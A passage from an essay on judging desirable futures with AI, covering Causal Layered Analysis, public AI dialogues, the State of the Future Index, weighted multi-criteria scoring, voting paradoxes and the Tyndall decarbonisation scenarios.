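The criteria can conflict. Adding futures to a map helps it on criterion 1 but tends to hurt it on criterion 4. Kuusi and colleagues say that such conflicts are sometimes helpful.

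Shala sees the list mainly as a contribution to shared standards, which futures research had only begun to develop. She adds that discussing the criteria at a 2015 conference was a step towards recognised places for criticism, and that criteria 5 and 6 reflect a concern for how the community responds.

The list fits worst with equal authority. Kuusi and colleagues write that it may sometimes be important that only key customers understand a map, and that people with an interest in blocking those customers' favoured futures do not. They also acknowledge that criteria 5 and 6 can conflict if well-informed customers benefit from the ignorance of others. A company that hoped to own most of the world's AI systems could commission a map that was rich in facts, economical with scenarios and clear only to its board. Shala concedes that decisions about relevance still depend on what the customer wants.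 Research can therefore meet the criteria and still serve a bad future.

### Can a fair discussion endorse a bad future?

The company's map would fail Longino's conditions, so a counterexample to them needs a discussion that meets all four. Engineers, economists, union leaders and ministers might debate future A for several years, publishing one another's objections, changing their plans in response, and giving nobody extra authority for being powerful. If they all wrongly assume that the AI systems doing the work cannot suffer, they may endorse a terrible future without anyone raising the main objection to it.

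Longino accepts that this can happen. According to Shala, Longino regards criticism as only a partial barrier, partly because values shared by a whole community may stay hidden. Her defenders can reply that no method guarantees success, that a more varied group would be more likely to notice the assumption, and that a community that stays open to criticism can correct itself later.

In science, the last point is usually enough, since a false theory about the stars does not prevent later astronomers from criticising it, but a bad choice about AI might prevent later criticism. If a few people came to control systems that everyone else depended on, they could ignore all objections. People who rely on open criticism to correct their mistakes have a reason to avoid any future that would end it. This excludes some versions of all three invented futures but does not help choose among the rest.

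It seems better to treat open criticism as a way of finding mistakes than as what makes a future good. A bolder reply is that a good future is simply one that survives fair criticism, which would mean that a fair discussion cannot endorse a bad one. This does not fit what critics say, because someone who objects that AI systems might suffer is giving suffering as the reason, not predicting that the group will eventually agree.

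### Four layers under one sentence

Longino's conditions expose an assumption only if someone in the group happens not to share it. Researchers in critical futures studies deliberately look for assumptions and ask whose interests they serve. Richard Slaughter, who did much to develop this approach, wanted futurists to examine the worldviews that make familiar problems and trends seem important. Shala quotes his definition of foresight, which begins with "opening to the future with every means at our disposal" and ends with choosing between options. The opening has to come first because people who take one future for granted don't think they have a choice.

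In Sohail Inayatullah's Causal Layered Analysis, researchers move through four layers, which Virmajoki describes as the litany of visible events, the social causes behind them, the worldview that makes sense of both, and the myths or metaphors beneath the worldview. Kuusi and colleagues suggest using the method to help customers understand their own prejudices. Researchers could apply it, for example, to the sentence "AI will free us from work."

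At the level of the litany, the sentence is read as a headline. People argue about how many jobs AI will take and by what year, and treat the answer as the main thing to know.

At the level of social causes, researchers ask why people work. Most need the wages. If an AI system takes over a woman's office job, she still has to pay rent, so whether she is free depends on who owns the system and whether anyone pays her an income. "Work" in the headline also usually means paid work. If she has small children, she may still have to look after them, unpaid, after she loses her salary.

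At the level of worldview, the sentence depends on seeing work as a burden and freedom as the absence of burdens. Someone who sees work as a contribution to other people would be more likely to say that AI will take our work away. The word "us" also suggests that the owner of a data centre and the person who cleans it want the same thing.

The underlying myth is probably that AI will liberate people from work, which is cast as a form of slavery. It resembles an older dream of a tireless servant, in which former workers become masters. Neither story gives people a reason to ask whether they will still be able to look after themselves.

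Researchers can then replace the metaphor and work back up to the headline. For example, the new metaphor could be society as a household that shares its chores. In the corresponding worldview, people owe one another a fair share of the work, and nobody should have too much. As AI reduces the total amount of work, the social task is to spread what remains more evenly, including unpaid work. The headline would then give the number of hours each adult works, including housework, instead of the number of jobs lost.

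### Whether critique can yield a target

Critique can also help set goals, which answers the complaint that it is only destructive. For example, a country could turn the household metaphor into a target that by 2035 no adult should have to do more than 25 hours of paid and unpaid work a week, with no loss of income. This target would rule out spending the whole AI budget on offices while carers still worked 60 hours a week, and the country could use time-use surveys to check whether it had met the target.

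The method gives no reason to prefer the household to the release from bondage. Exposing an assumption doesn't make it false, and for a miner with bad lungs, work may be exactly the burden that the headline implies. The household metaphor also rests on assumptions, such as that someone may assign the chores. Inayatullah could fairly reply that he wants to create alternatives, not to prove that one of them is best. But the 25-hour target would still need evidence about what such a life would be like, and people willing to argue for it.

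The analysis itself may also be mistaken. Virmajoki asks how researchers know that the layers they describe shape people's thinking, since their evidence is usually interviews and texts. Researchers could help test this by giving two randomly chosen groups the same description of future A, introduced to one group as a release from bondage and to the other as a household with fewer chores. If both groups rated it about equally, the metaphors would probably matter less than the analyst had thought.

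Slaughter later made the stronger claim that how well someone uses any method depends on their own level of development. Virmajoki asks how anyone identifies these levels, and what follows if a person at a low level produces useful results. The claim also makes an analysis very hard to contest and destroys equal authority, because defenders of the analysis can always attribute disagreement to the critic's immaturity.

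### What philosophy can add

Slaughter's claim comes from a long dispute in the journal *Futures* between supporters of his "integral" approach and supporters of Causal Layered Analysis over whether one framework could "subsume" the other. Virmajoki points out that "subsume" might mean that one framework logically implies the other, that one explains why the other works, or only that its supporters claim a higher rank for it. He thinks that neither such debates nor debates about whether the future really exists do much to improve research.

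He recommends two more modest uses of philosophy. Philosophy *of* futures studies examines what researchers do, what their methods assume and how their evidence supports their claims. He judges methods by their purposes, so he does not think that Causal Layered Analysis, which interprets meanings, is better or worse than a Delphi survey, which collects expert judgments. Researchers do philosophy *in* futures studies when they apply Rawls or Nozick to a scenario. Besides Rawls's principle about the worst off, they can also use his "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose a society without knowing their own place in it. Anyone who considered future C in this way would want to know how badly off its poorest community was.

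Philosophers can also help improve concepts. "Desirable future" could mean desirable by our values or by those of the people who will live in it. Virmajoki finds the first meaning a little arrogant, while the second depends on the values of people researchers cannot ask. He thinks researchers should choose the meaning that serves their work rather than look for the true one.

This is sensible advice, and it suggests that conditional advice, open criticism and critique need not conflict. A ministry with a settled goal needs technical norms, while one that has never considered an alternative may need Causal Layered Analysis. But judging methods by their purposes has the same limit as conditional advice. A ministry told "If you want more alternatives, use this method" still has to decide whether it should want more alternatives or get on with the plan it has. That decision requires a view about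 what matters, so judging methods depends mostly on philosophy *in* futures studies, where the theories disagree.

### What counts as a mistake

The approaches differ most clearly in what counts as an error. The judgment "countries should aim for future A, because AI will free us from work" illustrates the difference.

| Approach | What counts as a mistake | A possible mistake here |
| --- | --- | --- |
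| Bell's tests of reasons | The reason is false or irrelevant | People without jobs do not in fact feel freer |
| Conditional advice | The means fails or has hidden costs, or an expert presents the end as a scientific finding | Equal incomes require an authority that voters cannot remove |
| Open criticism | The group excludes critics or does not respond to them | Nobody consulted people who do unpaid care |
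| Critical futures studies | People take an assumption for a fact and overlook alternatives | The speaker sees work only as a burden |

Neither Lee's tests nor the other approaches settle how to weigh one group's loss against another's gain. A minister could avoid every mistake in the table, know that a tenth of the population would be miserable in future A, and still prefer it because the other nine tenths would be slightly more comfortable. Critics who say she is wrong need a criterion by which that much misery outweighs that much comfort.

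## Choosing the criteria of a good future

A minister may judge futures by how well people live on average, while her critics judge them by how badly off the worst-off are. Each is a value criterion, a feature by which people judge futures better or worse. Most lists of what makes a future good mix value criteria with other things.

### Criteria, indicators, means and thresholds

Health is a value criterion. Life expectancy is a measurable indicator of health, and hospitals are a means to health. "No child dies of a disease that doctors can cure" is a minimum threshold, which a future either meets or fails.

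An indicator can improve while the thing it stands for gets worse. Life expectancy would rise if doctors kept dying patients alive for one more painful year, but few people would call those patients healthier. The right indicator also depends on why people value something. *Towards a better future for biodiversity and people* (Kim, Peterson and colleagues) lists goals separately from policies and indicators, and one of its goals is satisfaction with life. People who value nature for its own sake may be more satisfied if they know other species are safe, while those who value its usefulness may care more about good products and a fair distribution of them.

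Something has instrumental value if it is useful as a means to something else, and intrinsic value if it is valuable as an end in itself. Money has only instrumental value, while friendship probably has both. *Conceptualizing Irreconcilable Disagreements in the Nature Futures Framework* (Woodhouse, 2026) repeats an old argument that not everything can be merely instrumental, because the question "useful for what?" would then never have a final answer.

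Woodhouse also contrasts two traditions on intrinsic value. G. E. Moore held that people have a duty to bring about as much of it as possible, while Immanuel Kant thought that rational beings have a dignity "raised above all price", which can override usefulness. A follower of Moore might let enough comfort outweigh some misery, but a follower of Kant is more likely to set a threshold, such as a rule that nobody may be left in misery for other people's convenience. The minister's critics could use this threshold to exclude her future without calculating anything. However, a strict threshold would also exclude any future in which a single person was miserable, and that is perhaps every future.

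### Where criteria come from

Moral theories are one source of criteria. They give reasons for their criteria, but they conflict with one another, as Kant's and Moore's do. People can also adopt criteria without noticing, by accepting a definition. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that every definition of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, depends on assumptions about what is worthwhile. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", which gives no weight to looking after one's own children.

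Existing agreements are a second source of criteria. Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) treats human rights as the framework for every other theme in AI governance. It also considers whether affected communities can make decisions at the lowest possible level, and recommends reading expert advice alongside current public attitudes. Most governments have already accepted human rights, at least on paper, so they provide a starting point. However, rights mostly set minimum standards. They rule out futures with torture or without elections, but all three invented futures could respect them. They also reflect the society that wrote them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 includes a right to work, and it is unclear what this would require in future A, where AI does nearly all paid work.

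Expert panels are a third source. They chose the criteria for the State of the Future Index, described below. The fourth source is public dialogue. *Future Making as Emancipatory Inquiry* defines desirable futures as collective judgments that the people concerned reach by deliberating about their values.

### The Global AI Dialogues

In one such public dialogue, the Global AI Dialogues, 284 people in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia discussed what a desirable future with AI could look like. *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI* (Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags) describes the one-day workshops, held between July and December 2024. *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues, 2025) covers part of the project in more detail and gives the total number of participants as 288.

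Local partners advertised the workshops through community groups, and anyone interested could register for one on either generative AI or facial processing. The researchers sorted the registrants by gender, age and knowledge of AI, then chose at random within each category so that each discussion group was mixed. They paid participants €50 in Germany, ₦37,500 in Nigeria and ¥4,000 in Japan, where the workshop lasted three and a half hours instead of six. The Tokyo event drew about 60 people, and its topics also included AI systems for responding to child abuse (University of Tokyo, 2024).

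Participants received reading material beforehand, heard short talks and tried the technology. Groups, mostly of four to seven people, then chose an area and a question. The areas for generative AI were education, public services, and arts and culture. For facial processing, the areas were policing and public spaces, surveillance by companies, and social interaction. One question about generative AI was "What if personal genAI learning companions were the new standard in education?" The groups wrote down the consequences, then the consequences of those consequences, up to four steps out. Cards prompted them to think about known risks. They voted on which consequences mattered most, rated how likely and how severe these were, agreed on an aim, and worked backwards to the measures needed to achieve it.

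The detailed results for generative AI cover 14 groups, with 76 people, in Nigeria, Japan and Germany. Ten groups chose education. The aim they shared was access, whether to knowledge, to public services or to making art. Nigerian groups hoped that students could learn well despite the shortcomings of the school system, while Japanese and German groups wanted lessons that suited each learner. The researchers identified seven requirements in what the groups said:

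| Requirement | Groups that raised it, of 14 |
| --- | --- |
| Accessibility, including cost and digital skills | 11 |
| Education and reflective use | 9 |
| Safety and robustness | 6 |
| Awareness of generative AI | 5 |
| Privacy protection | 4 |
| Governance structures | 4 |
| Ecological awareness | 1 |

They named risks including relying too much on AI, wrong or biased answers, and job losses among teachers and booksellers. They also worried that people without devices or skills would be left behind.

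Participants who discussed facial processing hoped mainly for public safety and convenience. Those in India and Germany were more critical than those in Bolivia, Nigeria and Japan. Ullstein and colleagues sort the risks they named into five groups:

- misuse of systems or data, and weak governance;
- inaccurate results, including bias and discrimination;
- loss of rights such as privacy and free expression, and changes in how people behave;
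- economic risks;
- environmental risks.

In a survey afterwards, 96 to 100 percent of participants in the generative AI workshops, depending on the country, said the technology could be part of a desirable future. For facial processing, the range was 75 to 100 percent. Over 90 percent of participants in both sets of workshops wanted legally binding rules.

This approval is weaker evidence than it looks. None of the 14 groups left AI out of their futures, though they were free to. However, the questions they were given began with the premise that the technology was already established. People who register for a day of talking about AI are also probably more interested in it than their neighbours. Hohendanner and colleagues do not claim that the participants represent their countries, and 54 of the 76 had a bachelor's degree. The questions were about tools much like those of 2024. The answers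 are useful to a ministry that wants to put AI tutors in schools, but nobody asked the participants whether they would want to live in a society without paid work.

### One number for the whole future

The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, has published its State of the Future Index since 2000. Theodore Gordon, who had presented the Delphi method with Olaf Helmer, developed it to show whether the outlook for the world is improving. The Millennium Project's *State of the Future Index* lists 29 variables for the version that runs to 2035:

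| Group | Variables |
| --- | --- |
| Economic | Income per person; unemployment; extreme poverty; foreign direct investment; spending on research and development |
| Health | Population growth; life expectancy; infant mortality; undernourishment; health spending per person; physicians per 1,000 people |
| Environmental | Safe drinking water; freshwater per person; biocapacity per person (what ecosystems can regenerate); forest area; greenhouse gases in the air; energy used per dollar of output; share of renewable energy |
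| Social and political | Transparency and corruption; adult literacy; income share of the richest tenth; secondary school enrolment; patent applications; armed conflicts; terrorist incidents; refugees; number of free countries; women in parliament; internet use |

Researchers forecast each variable from at least 20 years of data. International panels helped to choose the variables, their weights, and a "best" and a "worst" value for each. Gordon, Hughes and colleagues (2010), in *Producing State of the Future Indexes Using the International Futures Model*, explain the calculation. Each variable *x* gets a score for how far it has moved from worst to best. The scores are multiplied by their weights *w* and added up:

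*S* = sum of *w* × (*x* − worst) / (best − worst)

The index for any year is *S* for that year divided by *S* for a reference year. Gordon and colleagues give an example with two variables:

| Variable | Worst | Best | 2005 | 2020 | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life expectancy (years) | 75 | 83 | 77 | 80 | 0.80 |
| GDP per person ($) | 7,000 | 10,000 | 8,500 | 9,000 | 0.90 |

*S* in 2005 = 0.80 × 2/8 + 0.90 × 1,500/3,000 = 0.65

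*S* in 2020 = 0.80 × 5/8 + 0.90 × 2,000/3,000 = 1.10

Index in 2020 = 1.10 / 0.65 = 1.69

The formula also implies a trade-off between life expectancy and income that no panel voted on. In this example, one more year of life expectancy adds 0.1 to *S*, as does another $333 of income per person. In Gordon and colleagues' full model, a year is worth about $1,280, almost four times as much. That model also gives the two variables nearly equal weights, so the difference comes mostly from its worst and best values, which are much further apart, at about 28 and 84 years and about $500 and $76,000.

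A high index can also mislead, because it measures improvement since the reference year rather than how good things are, and countries that start low have more room to improve. With 2005 as the reference year, the model gave Zambia an index of 1.153 for 2020 and Canada 1.025, although *S* was 0.472 for Zambia and 0.680 for Canada.

People disagree about which direction is better for some variables. Gordon and colleagues note that most countries would welcome slower population growth, while South Korea worries about it. They therefore allow a second kind of national index, for which each country picks its own variables. Countries can compare their scores on this index only if they use the same variables and weights.

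The Millennium Project warns that progress in some areas can hide losses in others, and that the graph looks more precise than it is. The index is probably most useful for comparing policies. For example, researchers can run the forecast with and without a policy against corruption and may find that the policy harms something else, but they have to return to the separate variables to learn what.

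### Three kinds of value side by side

The Nature Futures Framework comes from IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity research for governments. The framework does not add its values together. Governments have committed to "living in harmony with nature" by 2050. Woodhouse points out that this goal differs from the Paris Agreement's aim of keeping warming well below 2°C, because people disagree about what harmony with nature would look like. People also disagree about what "AI should benefit everyone" would look like.

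IPBES's *The Nature Futures Framework* describes three perspectives and places them at the corners of a triangle:

- **Nature for nature:** species and ecosystems have intrinsic value.
- **Nature for society:** nature has instrumental value, for example because it provides food or clean water.
- **Nature as culture:** the relationships between people and nature are valuable, as when a community holds a forest sacred.

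A future can lie anywhere in the triangle, depending on how much it reflects each perspective. IPBES accepts that some worldviews may not fit into the triangle.

Kim and colleagues turn the three perspectives into three scales. A desirable future is typically one that improves on the present on all of them. Suppose a region is choosing between two invented plans for a wetland:

| | Nature for nature | Nature for society | Nature as culture | Sum |
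| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Plan X | 6 | 7 | 6 | 19 |
| Plan Y | 4 | 10 | 7 | 21 |

Someone who added up the scores would choose plan Y, but plan X is better by Kim and colleagues' standard because plan Y leaves the wetland's own species worse off than today. The main advantage of keeping the scales separate is that it makes this loss hard to overlook.

The standard does not help people choose between two plans that both improve everything, and it favours the status quo. A plan to close a profitable mine and save a forest would fail if people lost more from closing the mine than they gained from saving the forest, even if the mine should never have opened. Kim and colleagues also expect that, once the scores are high, people may be able to raise one only by lowering another. The region would then have to decide which value matters more.

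Woodhouse's more basic objection is that no one can stand halfway between valuing nature for itself and valuing it only for its uses, although the triangle implies that they can. Nature either has some value of its own or has none. A policy can lie halfway, for example by protecting half of a forest, and Woodhouse thinks that users of the framework have moved from discussing values to discussing policies without noticing.

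The same value can lead to opposite policies. Holmes Rolston and Oscar Horta both see intrinsic value in the non-human world, but Rolston wants people to leave wilderness alone, while Horta wants them to feed wild animals through the winter and vaccinate them. Woodhouse suggests that people first say what they value, then separately choose policies, and then explain the connection. The same procedure would suit AI, since two people who both value self-government might support different futures, one B and the other C.

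### Four tests for a list of criteria

Both designs depend on a good list, and four questions help to find the weak items on one.

**Does the item distinguish between the candidate futures?** "Access to knowledge", which the groups that discussed education all hoped for, probably does not, because A, B and C could all provide it. Bell's universal values are often too general to distinguish between them either. Such an item may still belong on the list as a threshold, in case somebody proposes a future that fails it.

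A list of criteria can count the same thing twice. The State of the Future Index includes both infant mortality and life expectancy. Statisticians calculate life expectancy from death rates at every age, including infancy, so when fewer babies die, both variables improve. This gives infant deaths extra weight that nobody chose. The Nature Futures Framework also has overlapping scales. Predators that control crop-eating animals count both as wild nature and as a service to farmers. Two items can affect each other and still both belong on the list, as long as people would care about each one if the other stayed the same.

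**Is the criterion a means rather than an end?** The index includes health spending, so a country that kept its people equally healthy for half the money would get a lower score. Gordon and colleagues' model gives the highest weight to research and development spending, well above infant mortality, although few people would want the spending if it produced nothing.

**Would the item still make sense in a very different society?** Patent applications are a rough sign of human inventiveness today, but they would be a poor one if AI systems made most inventions. More general items tend to last longer. MacAskill's "societal primary goods" are an attempt to find items that pass this test, as they are meant to be useful whatever people later decide to value.

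### Human control over AI

"Human control over AI" seems to favour future B, in which people still make the decisions. The description of A does not say who governs. In C, humans control every AI system, as owners or as communities, but a family could still be powerless against a system that belongs to the community next door. A dictator could also have perfect control over AI. The phrase can therefore mean either that some human can stop or correct an AI system, or that people have a say in the decisions that affect them, which is self-government.

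Control in the narrow sense is mostly a means to safety and self-government, so a list of criteria that contains all three counts something twice. For example, if an AI system had run a city's water supply for fifty years without a fault and no engineer could override it, someone who wanted control only for safety would have little to complain about. The residents still could not decide to send more water to the farms, and anyone who values self-government would object to that.

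The ability to stop or correct AI systems works better as a threshold than as something to maximise. Deleting this criterion would be risky, because nobody knows in advance that a system will run for fifty years without a fault. But more control is not always better; a heart patient, for example, would not want a doctor to have to approve every beat of her pacemaker.

The item may also need rewording in a society very different from today's. If some AI systems could suffer, complete human control over them might resemble slavery. Self-government would still make sense as a criterion, though people would have to decide whether those systems were among the governed.

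### Employment

"Employment" clearly separates future A from future B, but only because A is defined by the absence of paid work. Putting it on the list of criteria marks A down without giving a reason.

The same change can raise one measure of progress and lower another. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe Nils Nilsson's "employment test", which measures progress towards human-level AI by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. The Millennium Project's *World Building State of the Future Index*, which runs to 2050, includes unemployment among its 12 variables. If employers replaced workers as soon as machines could do their jobs, Nilsson's measure would rise, while higher unemployment would lower the index.

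The index would also count much of the harm more than once. Its other variables include income per person, extreme poverty and the richest tenth's share of income. If a factory closes and its workers become poor, several of these variables would worsen at once.

In future A, the unemployment rate might stop meaning anything, because it counts only people who are looking for work. If hardly anyone looked for a job, the rate could be close to zero, and the index would score a society without jobs as one with full employment. If people kept looking out of habit, the rate could be close to 100 percent, even though everyone would have the same income as before.

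Employment is also largely a means to income, purpose and the power to strike, so these make better criteria. Future A provides the income and may provide purpose. Using the power to strike as a criterion makes a problem with A easier to notice than using "employment" does. A government that does not need people's labour has less reason to listen to them, so supporters of A would have to explain what could replace the strike.

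Even people who accept all three criteria may rank them differently. A retired docker who remembers winning a strike might put bargaining power first, while a single mother behind on her rent might put income first.

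## Whose preferences count, and how much

A government that consults both the retired docker and the single mother gets two different rankings. Before it can say what "the public" wants from advanced AI, it has to decide who takes part, how much weight each judgment gets, and how to combine the judgments. These decisions are easy to confuse. For example, the docker may take part and still have little influence, because his whole union has one vote or because the voting rule ignores second choices.

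Stakeholders are the people and groups a choice affects, and a stakeholder weight is the share of influence one stakeholder's judgment has on the result. People who are left out have a weight of zero, and they also cannot suggest other options or change anyone else's mind.

### A weighted sum

The manual *Multi-criteria analysis* lists linear additive models among the standard techniques for comparing options. These models multiply scores by weights and add up the results, as the State of the Future Index does with one set of weights for everybody. If groups disagree about the weights, the calculation needs two steps. The first gives one group's total for one future:

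*T* = sum of *w* × *s*

Here *s* is the future's score on a criterion, from 0 to 100, and *w* is the weight that the group puts on that criterion. Each group's weights add up to 1. The second step combines the groups:

*V* = sum of *g* × *T*

Here *g* is the stakeholder weight of a group, *T* is that group's total, and *V* is the overall value of the future. The stakeholder weights also add up to 1.

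Suppose that everyone agrees on the following scores, which are as invented as the futures themselves:

| Future | Prosperity | Self-government | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: AI does the work, equal incomes | 90 | 30 | 50 |
| B: controllable tools, people decide | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| C: many local AI systems | 70 | 85 | 35 |

Three groups care most about prosperity, self-government and safety respectively. Each puts a weight of 0.6 on its favourite criterion and 0.2 on each of the others. The prosperity group's total for A is therefore 0.6 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.2 × 50 = 70. The full set of totals is:

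| Group | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prosperity | 70 | 64 | 66 |
| Self-government | 46 | 68 | 72 |
| Safety | 54 | 68 | 52 |

Each group has a different favourite. The overall winner depends on the stakeholder weights, given here in the same order as the groups:

| Stakeholder weights | A | B | C | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 56.7 | 66.7 | 63.3 | B |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 66.0 | 64.8 | 65.2 | A |
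| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 51.6 | 67.2 | 68.8 | C |

Every future wins once, although nobody has learned a new fact or changed their mind about what matters.

If the prosperity group's share of the influence varies and the self-government and safety groups split the rest equally, B wins until the prosperity group's share reaches 75 percent. At that point all three futures score 65, and above it A wins. The answer need not be arbitrary, because supporters of A have to explain why one group out of three deserves more than three quarters of the influence, and others can judge their explanation.

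### Reasons for unequal weights

They might say that the prosperity group has far more members, or that the choice affects its members more, such as when they are poor and A would double their incomes. Both are reasonable arguments, but they can conflict. For example, a fishing village that would lose its harbour to a data centre has few residents but a great deal at stake.

Expertise is a weaker reason for giving someone a larger *g* than it seems. An engineer's opinion should probably count for more than a docker's in scoring how safe B's tools would be (*s*), but not in deciding how much weight safety deserves (*w*). A ministry that gives its technical advisers a larger *g* gives them more influence over both.

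Even with equal weights, the ministry has to choose the units that get them. Suppose it gives every organisation the same weight, and the self-government group takes part as four organisations with identical views. Those four then have four sixths of the total weight, and C beats B by 67.7 to 67.3. Counting people instead of organisations would solve this, but the fishing village would then have hardly any weight.

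Attendance has similar effects. If the safety group cannot come to the meeting and the other two count equally, C wins with 69 to B's 66.

### When majorities go in a circle

A minister who distrusts all these numbers might prefer to hold a vote. From the totals, the groups rank the futures as follows:

- **Prosperity:** A, then C, then B.
- **Self-government:** C, then B, then A.
- **Safety:** B, then A, then C.

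If the groups are the same size, a majority prefers A to C (the prosperity and safety groups), C to B (prosperity and self-government), and B to A (self-government and safety). The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each group's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

When majority preferences form a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. A chairwoman who wants B holds the vote between A and C first. A wins that round and then loses to B. If she wants A, she starts with B and C, and if she wants C, she starts with A and B. In each case she can truthfully say that a majority preferred the winner to the option it beat in the final vote.

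Giving points for each place in the rankings does not help here, because with two points for first place and one for second, all three futures get three points. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is general. Any rule that produces a consistent group ranking of three or more options, whatever people's individual rankings are, has at least one of three faults: one person dictates the result, the rule sometimes overrides a unanimous preference, or the group's choice between two options can depend on how people rank a third.

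The weighted sum avoids the cycle because it counts how strongly each group prefers one option to another, which the rankings leave out. B wins under equal weights because even the prosperity group, which ranks it last, gives it 64, only 6 points below its favourite. By contrast, the self-government group gives A 26 points less than its favourite.

This works only if a point means the same to every group and the groups are honest. Suppose the self-government group exaggerates by reporting weights of 0, 1 and 0, as if it cared about nothing else. Its totals become 30, 70 and 85, so C, its favourite future, now beats B by 67.7 to 67.3.

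### Voting on reasons or on conclusions

A panel can also contradict itself when it votes on the reasons for an aim. Shala brings a problem of this kind, the philosopher Christian List's "discursive dilemma", into the theory of foresight. Suppose the members of a panel agree that their country should aim for B only if its AI tools will stay controllable and people will make good decisions with them:

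| | Will the tools stay controllable? | Will people decide well? | Aim for B? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Historian | Yes | No | No |
| Judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

They recommend B if they vote on the two reasons and draw the conclusion from the results, but reject B if they vote on the conclusion directly.

Someone who agrees with Bell that judgments should rest on testable reasons will probably want the panel to vote on the reasons, since outsiders can check those later. But the panel would then recommend an aim that two of its three members think is a mistake. It could at least publish the votes on both the reasons and the aim, which would give the minister much more information than the recommendation alone.

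### What "the best future" leaves out

"B is the best future" is an incomplete claim. A complete version would be "B is best on these scores, if the three groups count equally and we add up their totals". A critic can find every value judgment in that version and propose a different one. People who say only that B is best, or that "society" prefers it, have made the same judgments without stating them.

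Some claims don't depend on the weights. Suppose a fourth future scored 55, 60 and 60. B is better on all three criteria, so it would rank higher than the fourth future under any weights. Eliminating futures this way is a modest step, but anyone who objected would have to question the scores or the list of criteria rather than the weights.

B also has the highest minimum score. The lowest score any group gives it is 64, compared with 52 for C and 46 for A. A country that mainly wanted to avoid leaving any group very unhappy could choose B for that reason. Choosing the option with the highest minimum is also a rule for combining judgments, and the prosperity group could object to it.

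### The Tyndall scenarios

Researchers at the Tyndall Centre, a British partnership for climate research, had to decide how far to go with this arithmetic. They had worked out several ways in which Britain could cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 60 percent by 2050. Anderson, Mander and Larkin (2005), in *Decarbonising the UK*, describe five scenarios, which the team named after colours to avoid simple labels:

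| Scenario | Energy use in 2050 (million tonnes of oil equivalent) | Economic growth per year | Flying | Car use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 90 | 3.3% | Low growth | Falls |
| Blue | 130 | 1.6% | Medium growth | Low growth |
| Turquoise | 200 | 2.6% | Large growth | No growth |
| Purple | 330 | 3.9% | Very large growth | Large growth |
| Pink | 330 | 3.9% | Very large growth | Large growth |

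Britain was then using about 170. Purple and Pink have the same demand for energy. Purple meets it with nuclear power, renewables and hydrogen, while Pink has no hydrogen and adds coal and gas plants that capture their carbon dioxide.

All five scenarios meet the target, so the target gave no basis for choosing between them. The team therefore invited academics and stakeholders to a day-and-a-half workshop, described in *The Tyndall decarbonisation scenarios—Part I* (Mander, Bows and colleagues, 2008). The organisers divided the participants by expertise into four groups, covering the natural environment, the built environment and infrastructure, social and political effects, and economics. They hoped this would produce many criteria, let people with the right knowledge do the scoring, and reduce tension between people with different concerns.

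Each group then went through three steps:

1. Its members listed possible criteria. Each member had 24 votes, and the 12 criteria with the most votes stayed on the list.
2. They scored every scenario on the 12 criteria, comparing the scenarios with one another and with the present. When they could not agree on a score, the organisers kept the range of views.
3. Each member distributed another 24 votes among the 12 criteria, and the group added these up to get its weights.

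Someone who spread the 24 votes evenly would give each criterion two. Six votes would give a criterion a weight of 0.25. The organisers told participants to consider both how important a criterion was and how far apart the best and worst scenarios were on it. Clean rivers, for instance, deserve few votes if all five scenarios leave them equally clean.

Participants disagreed about whether it made sense to multiply the groups' scores by their weights, and the team decided against it. This was partly because scores for effects in 2050 were very uncertain, and partly because people use scales differently, so a point from one person may not mean the same as a point from another. The team instead plotted each scenario's scores on radar diagrams and looked for patterns.

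No one weighted the four groups against one another either, because there was not enough time. The workshop therefore produced values for *s* and *w* in the formula, but not for *g*. Mander and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether participants thought environmental criteria mattered more than social ones.

The workshop's experts nevertheless had little doubt, according to Anderson and colleagues, that the lower-energy Red and Blue scenarios were preferable to Turquoise, Purple and Pink. They agreed that Britain could not build all the infrastructure for the high-energy scenarios without seriously compromising sustainability. Almost all thought a society used to less energy would cope better if fuel prices jumped, foreign supplies became less secure, or climate science called for faster cuts. They disagreed about whether it would cope better with natural disasters. They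 considered the scenarios with a lot of nuclear power more vulnerable to war and terrorism.

The finding depends more on who took part than on how stakeholders were weighted, because the participants largely agreed. The organisers invited people for their expertise, and a family that needs its car to get to work might see Red's fall in car use differently. Participants also had no say in the 60 percent target, and nobody attended all three of the project's workshops. Many participants wanted to debate the scenarios' content when they were supposed to be scoring them, perhaps because they had not helped to write them.

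Experts can also overlook the same possibility, and no set of weights can select a future that nobody included. According to the Tyndall Centre's *UK energy experts call for wider range of plausible futures* (2026), researchers reviewed more than 80 British energy scenarios from 2000 to 2009 and found that Britain now uses far less energy than almost any of them projected. Ten energy researchers discussed the review in February 2026, and the resulting report recommends commissioning scenarios from a broader range of experts.

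### Turoff's policy Delphi

When people disagree more than the Tyndall experts did, an average can hide what a decision-maker most needs to know. Murray Turoff, an American computer scientist, introduced the policy Delphi in 1969 to bring out the disagreement. Earlier Delphi surveys, such as Helmer and Gordon's, had moved experts towards a shared forecast, but Turoff thought policy questions have no experts, only informed advocates and referees. He wanted the policy Delphi to draw out the strongest opposing views. Some sponsors may ask for a design that makes consensus unlikely.

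Between ten and fifty people take part, all of them anonymous. They answer questionnaires in several rounds and read one another's arguments in between. Turoff distinguished six phases:

1. The organisers and participants formulate the issue.
2. They list the options.
3. Participants take initial positions, which identifies the points they agree on, the unimportant points and the real disagreements.
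4. They give the reasons and assumptions behind the disagreements.
5. They assess one another's reasons.
6. They reconsider the options.

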